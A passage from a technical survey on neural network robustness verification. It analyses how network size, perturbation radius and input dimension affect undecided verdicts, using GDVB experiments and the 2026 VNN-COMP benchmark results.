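| Activation function | ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | ERAN (DeepPoly) | Number decided varied |
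| Input dimension | 1/16, 1/4 or all of the original | BaB | More decided at higher dimension |
| Range of input values | 1/4 to 4 times the original | ERAN (DeepZono) | Fewer decided with a wider range |
| Perturbation radius | 0.01 to 0.1 | Reluplex | Time could rise with the radius |
| Position of the input box | 10 locations | Neurify | Number decided varied |
| Trained weights | 10 training runs of one design | Planet | Number decided varied |

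The first trial varied only width. The network always had four layers, with 4, 16 or 64 neurons in each. Xu and colleagues trained each size 10 times and checked 100 robustness properties.

The second trial did not change depth alone. Because the total stayed at 256 neurons, the deeper networks were also narrower (one layer of 256, two of 128 or four of 64) and had fewer weights. With 784 inputs (one per pixel) and 10 outputs, the one-layer network has about 203,000 weights and the four-layer network about 63,000. Planet could take longer on the four-layer network, so in this trial difficulty could rise as the number of weights fell.

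In the last row, Planet decided different numbers of properties for networks of the same design that started training from different random weights. Each CNN-7 pair has only one standard and one wide network, which is too few to separate the effect of width from this variation.

These trials show that width and depth can matter, but not how much or how often. Xu and colleagues searched for cases where each factor made a difference, and they say they did not try to rank the factors. The effects also varied by verifier. Input dimension affected BaB's results but not Reluplex's, and the radius affected Reluplex's running time but not Neurify's.

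Xu and colleagues then built GDVB, a program that takes one network and property as a seed and generates variants of them. To change a network's size, GDVB rescales its layers and trains the result to imitate the seed. Trying every combination of factors would take too long, so GDVB chooses a small set of variants in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. With three factors at two levels each, four variants are enough:

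| Variant | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

This is efficient for comparing verifiers, but less suited to measuring the effect of a single factor. In the table, the neuron count is at 100% exactly when the other two factors are at the same level. If a verifier fails on variants 1 and 2 and succeeds on 3 and 4, the cause could be the neuron count or a particular combination of layers, and the four results aren't enough to determine which.

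The real sets varied seven factors. One seed was MNISTConvBig, a digit classifier with 48,074 neurons, which gave 30 problems. The other was DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images, has 82,669 neurons and gave 44 problems. Xu and colleagues trained each network five times and gave each of nine verifiers four hours per problem. On average, Neurify decided 22 of the 30 MNISTConvBig problems and ERAN with DeepPoly decided 21, leaving 27% and 30% undecided. The same two verifiers were the best on DAVE-2, where they left 56% and 58% undecided. DAVE-2 has more neurons and was harder, but it also takes larger images and came with a different property, so this comparison isolates the effect of size no better than comparing two unrelated benchmarks would.

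Within each set, the largest settings that a verifier could handle offer some evidence about individual factors. Reluplex could handle several fully connected layers but struggled with more neurons and with convolutional layers. Two ERAN variants, RefineZono and RefinePoly, handled deeper networks less well than the simpler variants they extend. They spend extra computation on tighter bounds and can run out of time before finishing. On the MNISTConvBig problems, RefinePoly decided 12.6 on average, against 21 for DeepPoly.

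Li and Nguyen object that retraining or distilling networks to make benchmarks takes a lot of resources, and that the correct answers are often unknown. The second objection matters for measuring the effect of size. If the verdict changes from verified to undecided when a wider network is retrained, the property may have become false, in which case no verifier could have proved it.

### Selecting hard questions removes the effect of size

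Duong and colleagues later used GDVB to build a set of hard problems. They started from a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons and generated 38 networks with about 700 to 5,100 neurons each. Combining these with 16 robustness properties gave 608 problems. They ran α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, MN-BaB, for 200 seconds on each problem and removed the ones that were solved, which left 90.

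With 900 seconds per problem, VeriStable proved 48 of the 90, α,β-CROWN 40, MN-BaB 20 and NeuralSAT 4. These counts can be used to compare the verifiers on hard problems, but the undecided rates, from 47% to 96%, depend mostly on the filter. Before filtering, the two leading verifiers together had left only 15% undecided after 200 seconds. If smaller networks were easier to verify, the filter would have removed more of their problems, and the remaining problems would understate the difference in difficulty between small and large networks. NeuralSAT's developers also made a GDVB set from photograph classifiers with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons. They kept only 60 instances, all known to be true, so that set has the same limitation.

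The digit set offers a clue about the CNN-7 timeouts. The verifiers eventually settled 51 of the 90 problems left after the filter, and all 51 properties were true. If the CNN-7 timeouts resemble these, many of them are robust images that needed more time or a better verifier. But 39 problems remained undecided, so the share of true properties among the 90 could be from 57% to 100%. That range includes the 74% at which the wide network would overtake the standard one.

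A set of three photograph classifiers comes closer to separating width from depth. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) used networks of different sizes, and OVAL21, a benchmark from the 2021 competition, uses a base, a wide and a deep version, with 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 ReLUs respectively. The wide and deep networks each have about twice as many ReLUs as the base network and differ from each other by only 8%, so comparing them would show whether it matters if the additional neurons add width or depth.

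Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network, a network that operates on nodes and connections, to choose which neuron a verifier should split next. It cut both the number of cases and the running time by about half compared with the best hand-designed rule. A rule learned on small networks also performed similarly on larger ones. This helps with verifying large networks, because generating training data for the rule takes much less computation on small ones. However, they compared splitting rules on the same network, so their results don't show how the number of cases grows with network size. If a large network needs a thousand times as many cases as a small one, it still does after both numbers are halved.

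OVAL21 contains 30 instances, and the radius for each image was tuned until the instance was hard. If the deep network is harder to verify than the base network at any given radius, tuning gives it a smaller radius, and its instances end up about as difficult as the others. The effect of size then appears in the radii instead of the undecided rate, so comparing the radii at which the three networks become hard would be more informative than comparing their timeouts.

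Tuning doesn't make the instances equally hard for every verifier. With 360 seconds per instance, the five verifiers Troxell and colleagues tested each settled between 3 and 20 of the 30. No more than two verifiers could prove any one of instances 10 to 16. In all seven, the margin was sensitive to the equivalent of more than 1,000 inputs at once, over twice the highest value in the benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers. Troxell and colleagues thought this spread of sensitivity was the likely obstacle.

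### Networks built without training

Researchers can avoid the variation between training runs by generating the weights directly. One family of such networks, the two-level lattice networks, comes in a regular series of sizes. A lattice network starts with N linear functions of its input, ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, and has M lists that each name some of these functions. It takes the smallest value in each list and outputs the largest of these minima:

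y = max over lists j of (min over functions i in list j of ℓᵢ(x))

James Ferlez, Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry used such networks in 2022 to test Fast BATLLNN, a verifier designed only for lattice networks, against general-purpose verifiers. The general-purpose verifiers timed out more often as the networks grew. Ferlez later turned some of the networks into a competition benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe. Whatever its size, every network has one output and two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. The sizes run from N = M = 8 to N = M = 64 in steps of 8, with 30 randomly generated networks of each size, so no training run can favour one size over another.

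Width and depth still grow together, so the experiment measures their combined effect. With N lists of up to N functions each, the network may have to compare 64 values when N = 8 and 4,096 when N = 64. If it finds each minimum by comparing values two at a time, it needs log₂N rounds, which is three when N = 8 and six when N = 64.

It also provides an unusually clear case in which the network grows much faster in difficulty for general-purpose verifiers than the underlying question requires. Suppose the property is that the output stays below some number c. Whether it does at a given point depends only on which of the N linear functions are below c there. Each function equals c along a straight line in the two-dimensional input space, and N lines divide a plane into at most

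1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

regions. Within a region, no function crosses c, so checking one point settles the whole region. That makes at most 37 checks for N = 8 and 2,081 for N = 64, which a computer can do almost instantly.

A general-purpose verifier can't use this shortcut. The benchmark encodes each lattice as an ordinary stack of fully connected layers with many zero weights, and the verifier has to bound and split it like any other network. The timeouts thus reflect a mismatch between the verifier's method and the network's structure. The number of regions grows roughly as N to the power of the number of inputs, so the shortcut works well with two inputs but would be infeasible with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

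The undecided rate on this benchmark also mixes easy and hard questions. For each network, Ferlez chose a random direction for the inequality and a random threshold, which was about equally likely to fall inside or outside the range of the network's outputs. A counterexample always exists if the threshold is inside the range, and exists half the time if it is outside. About three quarters of the properties are therefore false, and with only two inputs, a search should often find a counterexample quickly. Network size is more likely to make verification difficult for the remaining quarter, which require proofs.

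A 2026 experiment by Troxell and colleagues varied width alone. They used networks with one hidden layer that raises each neuron's value to a power d instead of applying a ReLU. The output is then a polynomial, and they could place each test input at a chosen distance from a known point on the decision boundary. They searched numerically for other nearby parts of the boundary, then ran α,β-CROWN on the remaining instances with a limit of 300 seconds. They started with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and d = 10, and changed one of these numbers at a time, with five instances per setting.

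| Setting changed | Values | Timeouts out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 | 0 at every width |
| Inputs | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 0 at every dimension |
| Power d | 2 to 16 | 0 at every power |
| | 18, 20, 22 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Gap between the box and the known boundary point | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 0, 1, 4 |

Increasing the number of hidden neurons tenfold did not change the undecided rate and barely changed the time, which stayed between 6 and 8 seconds. Raising the power or moving the box closer to the boundary did produce timeouts. With only five instances per setting, a small effect of width could easily go undetected. The networks are also shallow, so the results don't show what happens when looser bounds pass through several more layers. They do show that width can grow tenfold without making a question noticeably harder, provided the rest of the question stays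 easy.

Depth can also increase without causing timeouts. Troxell and colleagues' networks that map all allowed inputs to a single point had up to 50 layers after that point. Their networks that shrink changes at each block had 2 to 10 blocks and 4 to 64 channels. Neither family caused a timeout in any verifier that supported it. Average times on the second family ranged from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT, so those networks weren't trivial for every verifier.

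Troxell and colleagues also tried parameter count and layer count as measures of difficulty but dropped both. Parameter count did not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones. Layer count depended too much on the architecture, and they concluded that depth creates difficulty only through effects such as loose bounds and unstable neurons, which other measures capture better.

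## How do perturbation radius and input dimension change the undecided rate?

The perturbation radius is part of the verification query, so researchers can vary it without training a new network. Its effect is also easier to predict than that of width or depth, because a proof for one box covers every smaller box around the same image, and a counterexample in one box also lies in every larger one.

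### Why the rate rises and then falls

For each correctly classified image, there is a largest radius, r, at which the network is robust. A verifier can prove robustness only up to some radius p, which is at most r, and an attack succeeds only from some radius a, which is at least r. The verdict is undecided at radii between p and a. The undecided rate starts near zero, because a tiny radius is below p for almost every image. It rises as the radius passes p for more images, then falls back towards zero as the radius passes a for almost all of them.

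At any radius ε, the undecided share is the share of images that survive the attack minus the share that the verifier certifies. If we plot this share against ε, the area under the curve equals the average of a − p over the images. Looser bounds lower p and weaker attacks raise a, so both increase the area, but the radii at which the undecided share grows depend on how robust the images are. In the example worked by hand earlier, interval bounds leave every radius from 0.75 to 1.5 undecided, while the straight-line bounds leave none.

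The table extends this to three invented networks and a perfect attack, so a = r:

- Network A has values of r spread evenly from 0 to 10 brightness steps, and the verifier's proofs reach 80% of r.
- Network B is just as robust, but its bounds are looser and proofs reach only 40% of r.
- Network C has the same loose bounds as B and is half as robust, with r spread from 0 to 5.

| Radius | A undecided | B undecided | C undecided |
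|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | 15% | 40% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If B were a larger version of A, size would appear to make the undecided rate six times as high at a radius of 4 but have no effect at 8. C is worse than A in both respects, yet it has no undecided images at a radius of 6, because the attack succeeds on every image.

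The fall disappears when the undecided rate is calculated only over images that survive the attack. Among these, A's undecided share rises from 3% at a radius of 1 to 17% at 4 and 100% at 8, and it stays at 100% for larger radii. The fall occurs because fewer properties are true as the radius grows, and the verifier gets no better at proving those that are.

Real verifiers fall further behind as the radius grows, because wider ranges make more neurons unstable and loosen the relaxation at each one. If the central values of the neurons' inputs are spread evenly around zero, the number of unstable neurons grows roughly in proportion to ε. In the rough model used earlier, where k unstable neurons produce 2^(k/4) cases, a verifier that can just handle 80 unstable neurons would handle about 93 given ten times the time, which would extend its provable radius by only about a sixth.

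### Traffic signs at five radii

The CNN-7 timeouts at 2/255 and 8/255 don't belong to the same curve, because Kaulen trained a separate network for each radius.

The competition's traffic-sign benchmark keeps the networks fixed as the radius changes. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained three binarised road-sign classifiers, which restrict most weights and activations to −1 or 1. They tested each network on three images at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps. Each of the 45 resulting instances had a time limit of 480 seconds.

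Ladner and colleagues didn't label the instances by radius in their published 2026 results, but the instances come in nine groups of five. Within every group, the time α,β-CROWN needs never rises from one instance to the next, as one would expect if the radius increases along the group. The table is based on the assumption that it does increase.

| Radius | Falsified by α,β-CROWN | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Slowest falsification | Undecided by Vibecheck | Undecided by PyRAT |
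|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 316 s | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 3 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 246 s | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 4.0 s | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2.7 s | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 15 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2.3 s | 1 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

For α,β-CROWN, the undecided rate on the same networks drops from 89% to zero as the perturbation radius grows and the properties become easier to refute. No verifier proved any of the 45 properties, so the table shows only the range of radii where the rate falls. The range where it rises must lie below the smallest radius in the benchmark, or between the first two.

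Binarised networks probably make both proofs and attacks harder. A ReLU whose input range only just crosses zero adds almost no looseness, but a unit that outputs the sign of its input can jump from −1 to 1 as soon as that range includes zero. Many attacks follow the network's slope, which gives them little guidance here because the sign function is flat everywhere except at the jump.

The differences between the tools come entirely from the search for counterexamples. For what appears to be the same image, PyRAT found a counterexample at a radius of 10 but none at 15, although the first one would have been valid at 15 too. So an undecided verdict at a large radius can result from a failed search alone.

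### An older comparison over eleven radii

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) ran ERAN, then widely regarded as the most scalable sound verifier, on 33 digit classifiers with up to 88,500 hidden units. They used its DeepZono method, allowed 600 seconds per image, and tested 11 radii from 0.01 to 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. ERAN verified fewer images as the radius grew. Above 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, it was inconclusive on more than half the images.

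This curve doesn't come back down, because in this setup ERAN could prove properties but not disprove them. Some of the inconclusive cases at large radii must be images on which the network isn't robust, and a good attack would have removed them from the undecided count by finding counterexamples.

Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, a tool that gives a different kind of answer. It draws random inputs from the box, counts how many the network misclassifies, and reports whether their share is below a threshold. A small sample is enough when the true share is far from the threshold, so PROVERO tests easy hypotheses first. In one of their examples, a direct estimate would need over 55 million samples, while PROVERO needs 4,246. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of neurons or inputs. PROVERO reached an answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left inconclusive. It also answered more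 than 98% of the questions about five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ERAN timed out every time on these classifiers.

However, a "yes" from PROVERO is a much weaker statement than a proof. With the settings for the ERAN comparison, it means with 99% confidence that at most about 0.11% of the box is misclassified. In high dimension, that leaves plenty of room for an attacker. Suppose the classifier's score is a plain sum over n pixels with equal weights w:

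- An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the score by nwε.
- Random changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of wε√(n/3).
- The attacker's change is therefore √(3n) standard deviations, or about 48 for a digit image with 784 pixels.

A share of 0.11% corresponds to only about 3 standard deviations. PROVERO would keep returning "yes" up to roughly 16 times the radius at which the first counterexample appears.

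The largest radius at which PROVERO answered "yes" had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest radius at which a standard attack succeeded. PROVERO is therefore useful for ranking networks by robustness, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions left without a proof.

### Splitting the input box

The number of inputs matters most for verifiers that split on inputs instead of neurons. Such a verifier still uses branch and bound, but each split halves one input's range, which can stabilise many neurons at once. Input splitting also works for any activation function, and the number of pieces the input region is split into does not depend directly on the number of neurons.

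The number of inputs matters when a verifier cuts the input region into pieces. Cutting every input's range into quarters produces 4ᵈ pieces for d inputs, which is 16 for two inputs, 1,024 for five and 4,096 for six, but about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. A verifier can avoid most of these pieces if only a few inputs affect the answer, or if the property is easy to prove on large pieces. When thousands of inputs each contribute a little, no short sequence of cuts helps much.

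Results from the 2026 competition show the effect of splitting when there are few inputs. SuperSimple never splits, while PyRAT can split the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 54 | 139 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | 59 | 14 | 59 |
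| cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The cersyve properties cover the controller's entire state space, a far larger set than the slight changes to one image. Because the controller has so few inputs, verifiers can often decide properties over a set that large.

Tool developers have long chosen the type of split to suit the problem. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report that the developers of MN-BaB selected its modes by hand for each benchmark, with input splitting as one of the options. Agate had no such choice, because it could prove properties only by combining interval bounds with input splitting. All 254 of its proofs in 2026 came from benchmarks with at most 100 inputs, and 253 of them from benchmarks with at most 30. But it proved nothing on LinearizeNN or cersyve,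 so having few inputs isn't enough if the tool is immature or its bounds are poor.

The nominal input dimension can also be a misleading guide to difficulty, because a property may let only a few inputs vary, or let many vary only slightly. The networks in one aerospace benchmark, which predict the remaining life of components, have 400 to 800 inputs, but its robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of them vary. Seven tools decided all 62 instances. In MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor scenes, all 5,376 inputs can vary, but the box only has to contain the effect of tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 instances.

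A given perturbation radius ε is a harsher test when the network has more inputs. Suppose each weight in a linear score shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so that random changes have the same effect at every input size. The worst-case change still grows like ε√n. An ImageNet-sized image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so under this scaling a radius of 1/255 can change the score as much as a radius of 7/255 would on CIFAR-10. Comparing undecided rates on the two datasets at equal ε would mix the effect of input size with the effect of network size.

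### What the VGGNet16 proofs cover

Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the competition's VGGNet16 benchmark, which consists of 18 properties and a single network with 138 million parameters. The perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Bak chose the pixels at random.

Some tools could already analyse VGGNet in 2022. Müller and colleagues report that nnenum's developers made this possible for their tool that year by converting max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, into several ReLU layers. In 2026, four tools decided at least some of the VGGNet instances, and every verdict was a proof.

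| Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 | 15 proved, 9–26 s each | 15 proved, 35–36 s | 15 proved, 35–59 s | 15 proved, 46–63 s |
| Last 3 | 3 proved, 1,051–1,103 s | 1 proved, 1,059 s | 0 proved | 0 proved |
| Undecided rate | 0% | 11% | 17% | 17% |

The competition report gives no pixel count or radius for the individual instances, but the running times fall into two clear groups, and the last three instances probably let many more values change than the first 15. α,β-CROWN also had little time to spare on these three, because the benchmark's six hours allow an average of 1,200 seconds per instance. It would have left them undecided under the 1,000-second limit that Kaulen used for the CNN-7 networks.

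VGGNet16's first layer applies 3 × 3 filters in 64 channels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons, or about 0.02%. The change spreads over more of the image in later layers, but if it is small, few neurons there will be close enough to zero to become unstable. A verifier still needs time and memory to compute bounds through such a large network, but it may hardly need to search.

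Proving an instance in which every input value changes is more impressive, and α,β-CROWN must have proved at least one, because it proved all 18 properties. How impressive this is depends on the radius, since even a box with 150,528 dimensions leaves nearly all neurons stable if it is small enough. The times for α,β-CROWN's three slow proofs were within 5% of one another. This suggests that the time went to computing bounds, which takes a fixed amount of time, rather than to a long search, whose length would normally vary between properties.

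"Verified a 138-million-parameter network" therefore means that a tool proved 18 statements about small regions around selected photographs, most of them quickly. These proofs don't show that the network is robust on most images, or that a verifier could prove robustness at the radii researchers use for CIFAR-10. They also don't establish a certified accuracy, which would require using the same radius on a representative set of test images.

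## Does network size predict the undecided rate across competition benchmarks?

Network size only weakly predicts the undecided rate across competition benchmarks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN decided every instance on the largest network, VGGNet16, but left 38.5% of instances undecided on two vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The benchmarks come from different people with different aims, and the competition's rules leave many design choices to them, so comparing benchmarks mixes the effect of size with the effects of those choices.

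### How the competition produces its counts

Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its networks, its properties and a time limit for each instance. The limits can total at most six hours per benchmark, so a proposer can include six instances at an hour each or 100 at 3.6 minutes each. According to statistics from Ladner and colleagues, two benchmarks exceeded this cap in 2026: LinearizeNN, with 15 hours, and ml4acopf, a set of networks for power grids, with 11.5 hours.

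The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three types that cost the same. One has a GPU with 16 GB of memory, another has a GPU with 24 GB, and the third has no GPU but more processors and more ordinary memory. Some tools start slowly, so the organisers measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and allow for it in the time limits.

A correct verdict, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% (150/160) chance of being right. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark that tests verifiers for false proofs, α,β-CROWN got 59 of 60 instances right and one wrong, and scored 440 points. Vibecheck decided only 53 but made no mistakes, and scored 530.

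The best score on each benchmark then becomes 100, and the other tools' scores scale in proportion. The final ranking therefore gives a benchmark with 12 instances as much weight as one with 1,080, whereas a simple count of decided instances gives more weight to larger benchmarks.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the property's conditions exactly, because any tolerance there would change the problem the tools were asked to solve. The output may miss by up to 0.0001, but a counterexample that needs this tolerance doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. A tool therefore loses points for a false "verified" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

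### The 2026 benchmarks by size

The table lists the 24 benchmarks of the regular track, which at least half of the teams voted to include. They appear in order of their largest network's parameter count, except for two without a reliable count. The "best reliable" column gives the highest fraction decided by any tool that made no mistakes on that benchmark. It excludes SobolBox's results and one result from the tool ACT, for reasons given below.

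| Benchmark | Network type | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Best reliable decided fraction | Not decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, drone control | Fully connected | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 0 |
| cersyve, safety certificates | Fully connected, skip connections | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentences | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 0 |
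| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 0 |
| SAT ReLU, logic formulas | Fully connected | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| ViT, photographs | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 77 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | Mixed | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 0 |
| Collins RUL, component life | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% | 0 |
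| ReluSplitter, rewritten networks | Fully connected, convolutional | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,072 | 120 | 100% | 0 |
| ml4acopf, power grids | Fully connected, with sigmoid, sine and cosine | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 98.6% | 1 |
| Dist Shift, sheared digits | Fully connected, with sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 | 100% | 0 |
| CORA, digits and photographs | Fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84.4% | 28 |
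| MalBeWare, malware | Fully connected, convolutional | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 0 |
| SoundnessBench, verifier test | Convolutional | 1.7 million | 12,000 | 60 | 88.3% | 1 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised convolutional | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 80.0% | 9 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | Convolutional, skip connections | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89.0% | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | Convolutional, skip connections | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 40 |
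| MetaRoom, indoor scenes | Convolutional | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99.0% | 1 |
| NN4Sys, databases and video streaming | Fully connected, convolutional | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% | 0 |
| Lattice networks | Fully connected | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 0 |
| cGAN, image generation | Convolutional, transformer | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 1 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 0 |
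| YOLO, object detection | Convolutional, skip connections | No reliable figure | 8,112 | 72 | 91.7% | 6 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Convolutional | No figure | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63.3% | 22 |

Most of the sizes come from a table in the competition report, but its row for YOLO must be wrong. The row lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, but the benchmark has only one network, which takes images of 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values. The input range and the upper parameter figure match the row for NN4Sys, so they are probably a copying error. The same YOLO row already appears in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues.

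Some of the other figures can be recalculated from the benchmark descriptions, and the results match the table. An ACAS Xu network with five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs has 13,305 parameters. The safeNLP classifier has 4,226, and CORA's networks have 575,260 for digits and 1,147,260 for colour images.

The input column is less dependable. In Dist Shift, 784 of the 792 inputs are image pixels that the property holds fixed, so apparently only eight can vary.

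### Where the undecided instances are

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 93.8%. The other 209 consist of 208 undecided instances and the wrong answer on SoundnessBench. Five image-classification benchmarks account for 190 of them: ViT, CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training. Thirteen of the 24 benchmarks, including the largest network and the smallest, have none.

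A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Across the 22 benchmarks with usable sizes, the rank correlation between the parameter count of the largest network and α,β-CROWN's undecided rate is 0.31. Two unrelated quantities would give a correlation further from zero than 0.42 about one time in 20, so 0.31 could easily arise by chance. The undecided rate correlates somewhat more strongly with the number of inputs, at 0.46. Both correlations are sensitive to a single benchmark, since leaving out VGGNet16 raises them to 0.40 and 0.57.

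Splitting the benchmarks by number of inputs gives a much clearer result. Twelve benchmarks contain only networks with fewer than 1,000 inputs, and α,β-CROWN failed to decide just 2 of their 1,968 instances, although some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters. On the other twelve benchmarks, it failed to decide 207 of 1,405 instances, or 14.7%.

Networks with many inputs aren't always hard to verify, though. On MalBeWare, whose networks have about 4,000 inputs, even SuperSimple decided 149 of the 150 instances without splitting. The two groups of benchmarks also cover different kinds of problems. Most of those with many inputs test whether an image classifier is robust, while many of those with few inputs concern controllers and other systems that naturally have few inputs.

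### How pooling misleads

The safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, almost a third. Its classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN decided every instance. Excluding safeNLP lowers α,β-CROWN's decided fraction from 93.8% to 90.9%. The drop is larger for weaker tools such as SuperSimple, which falls from 46.0% to 31.7%.

Pooling distorts comparisons between sizes even more, because leaving out one benchmark can change whether size seems to matter. On benchmarks whose networks all have fewer than 100,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 77 of 1,658 instances, or 4.6%. On those whose networks all have more than a million, it failed on 64 of 478, or 13.4%, almost three times the rate. Without safeNLP, however, the figure for the small networks is 77 of 578, or 13.3%, which is nearly the same as for the large ones. If we keep safeNLP and leave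 out the transformers instead, the small networks have no undecided instances.

The undecided rate also depends on which instances are counted. CORA's rate is 15.6%, compared with 38.5% for the transformers. But α,β-CROWN falsified 127 of CORA's 180 instances and proved only 25 of the remaining 53. If we count only the instances that no tool falsified, CORA's undecided rate rises to 53%, while the transformers' rate stays at 38.5% because α,β-CROWN falsified none of them. By this measure, ordinary fully connected networks were harder to decide than transformers, at least within CORA's time limit.

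### Why these results can't isolate the effect of size

Some proposers remove easy questions. The α,β-CROWN team built the CIFAR-100 benchmark from random test images and dropped those that CROWN could prove robust without splitting. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. The 20% undecided rate therefore applies to a selection of harder images. If CROWN could prove half of all test images robust, the undecided rate on an unfiltered sample would be about 10%.

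The filter also helps explain why SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN-style bounds, proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties. The team filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way, and SuperSimple proved none of its properties either. The safeNLP proposers chose their instances at random, so comparing safeNLP with CIFAR-100 means comparing a random sample with one chosen to be difficult.

Time limits also differ between benchmarks. Each instance gets 20 seconds in safeNLP, 30 in CORA, 100 in CIFAR-100 and ViT, and an average of 1,200 in VGGNet16. A benchmark with few instances can allow more time for each, and VGGNet16, the largest network, has only 18. Under the CIFAR-100 limit, VGGNet16's undecided rate would have been 17% instead of zero.

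CORA's proposers set a short time limit to encourage fast verification. They used only an hour and a half of the six hours available, so they could have allowed two minutes per instance, four times the limit they chose. The extra time might not have settled many of the 28 undecided instances, because it allows only about two more levels of splitting.

The largest networks also tend to have properties that are easier to verify. Among networks known to have more than 10 million parameters, only VGGNet16 has more than 308 inputs, and most of its properties probably let few inputs change.

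Finally, many networks are too large to enter in the competition. To simplify verification, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of YOLO with a much smaller network and made their vision transformers shallow and narrow. Their CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks in 2022 but now has only two, both medium-sized.

In the safeNLP benchmark, a large language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and verifiers check only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The benchmark's proposers reworded each sentence in various ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in that box, but it doesn't guarantee that Sentence-BERT will place a new rewording inside it.

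If proposers shrink their networks until today's tools can decide some instances but not all, the undecided rate will stay moderate no matter how hard larger networks are to verify. Long time limits, narrow properties and missing networks all make large networks look easier than they are, while filtering makes medium-sized image classifiers look harder. The true effect of size could therefore be much stronger than a correlation of 0.31 suggests, but we can't tell how strong from these results.

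### Verdicts that may not be proofs

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, and no other tool proved more than 111. If we accepted ACT's answers, the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN failed to decide would count as decided.

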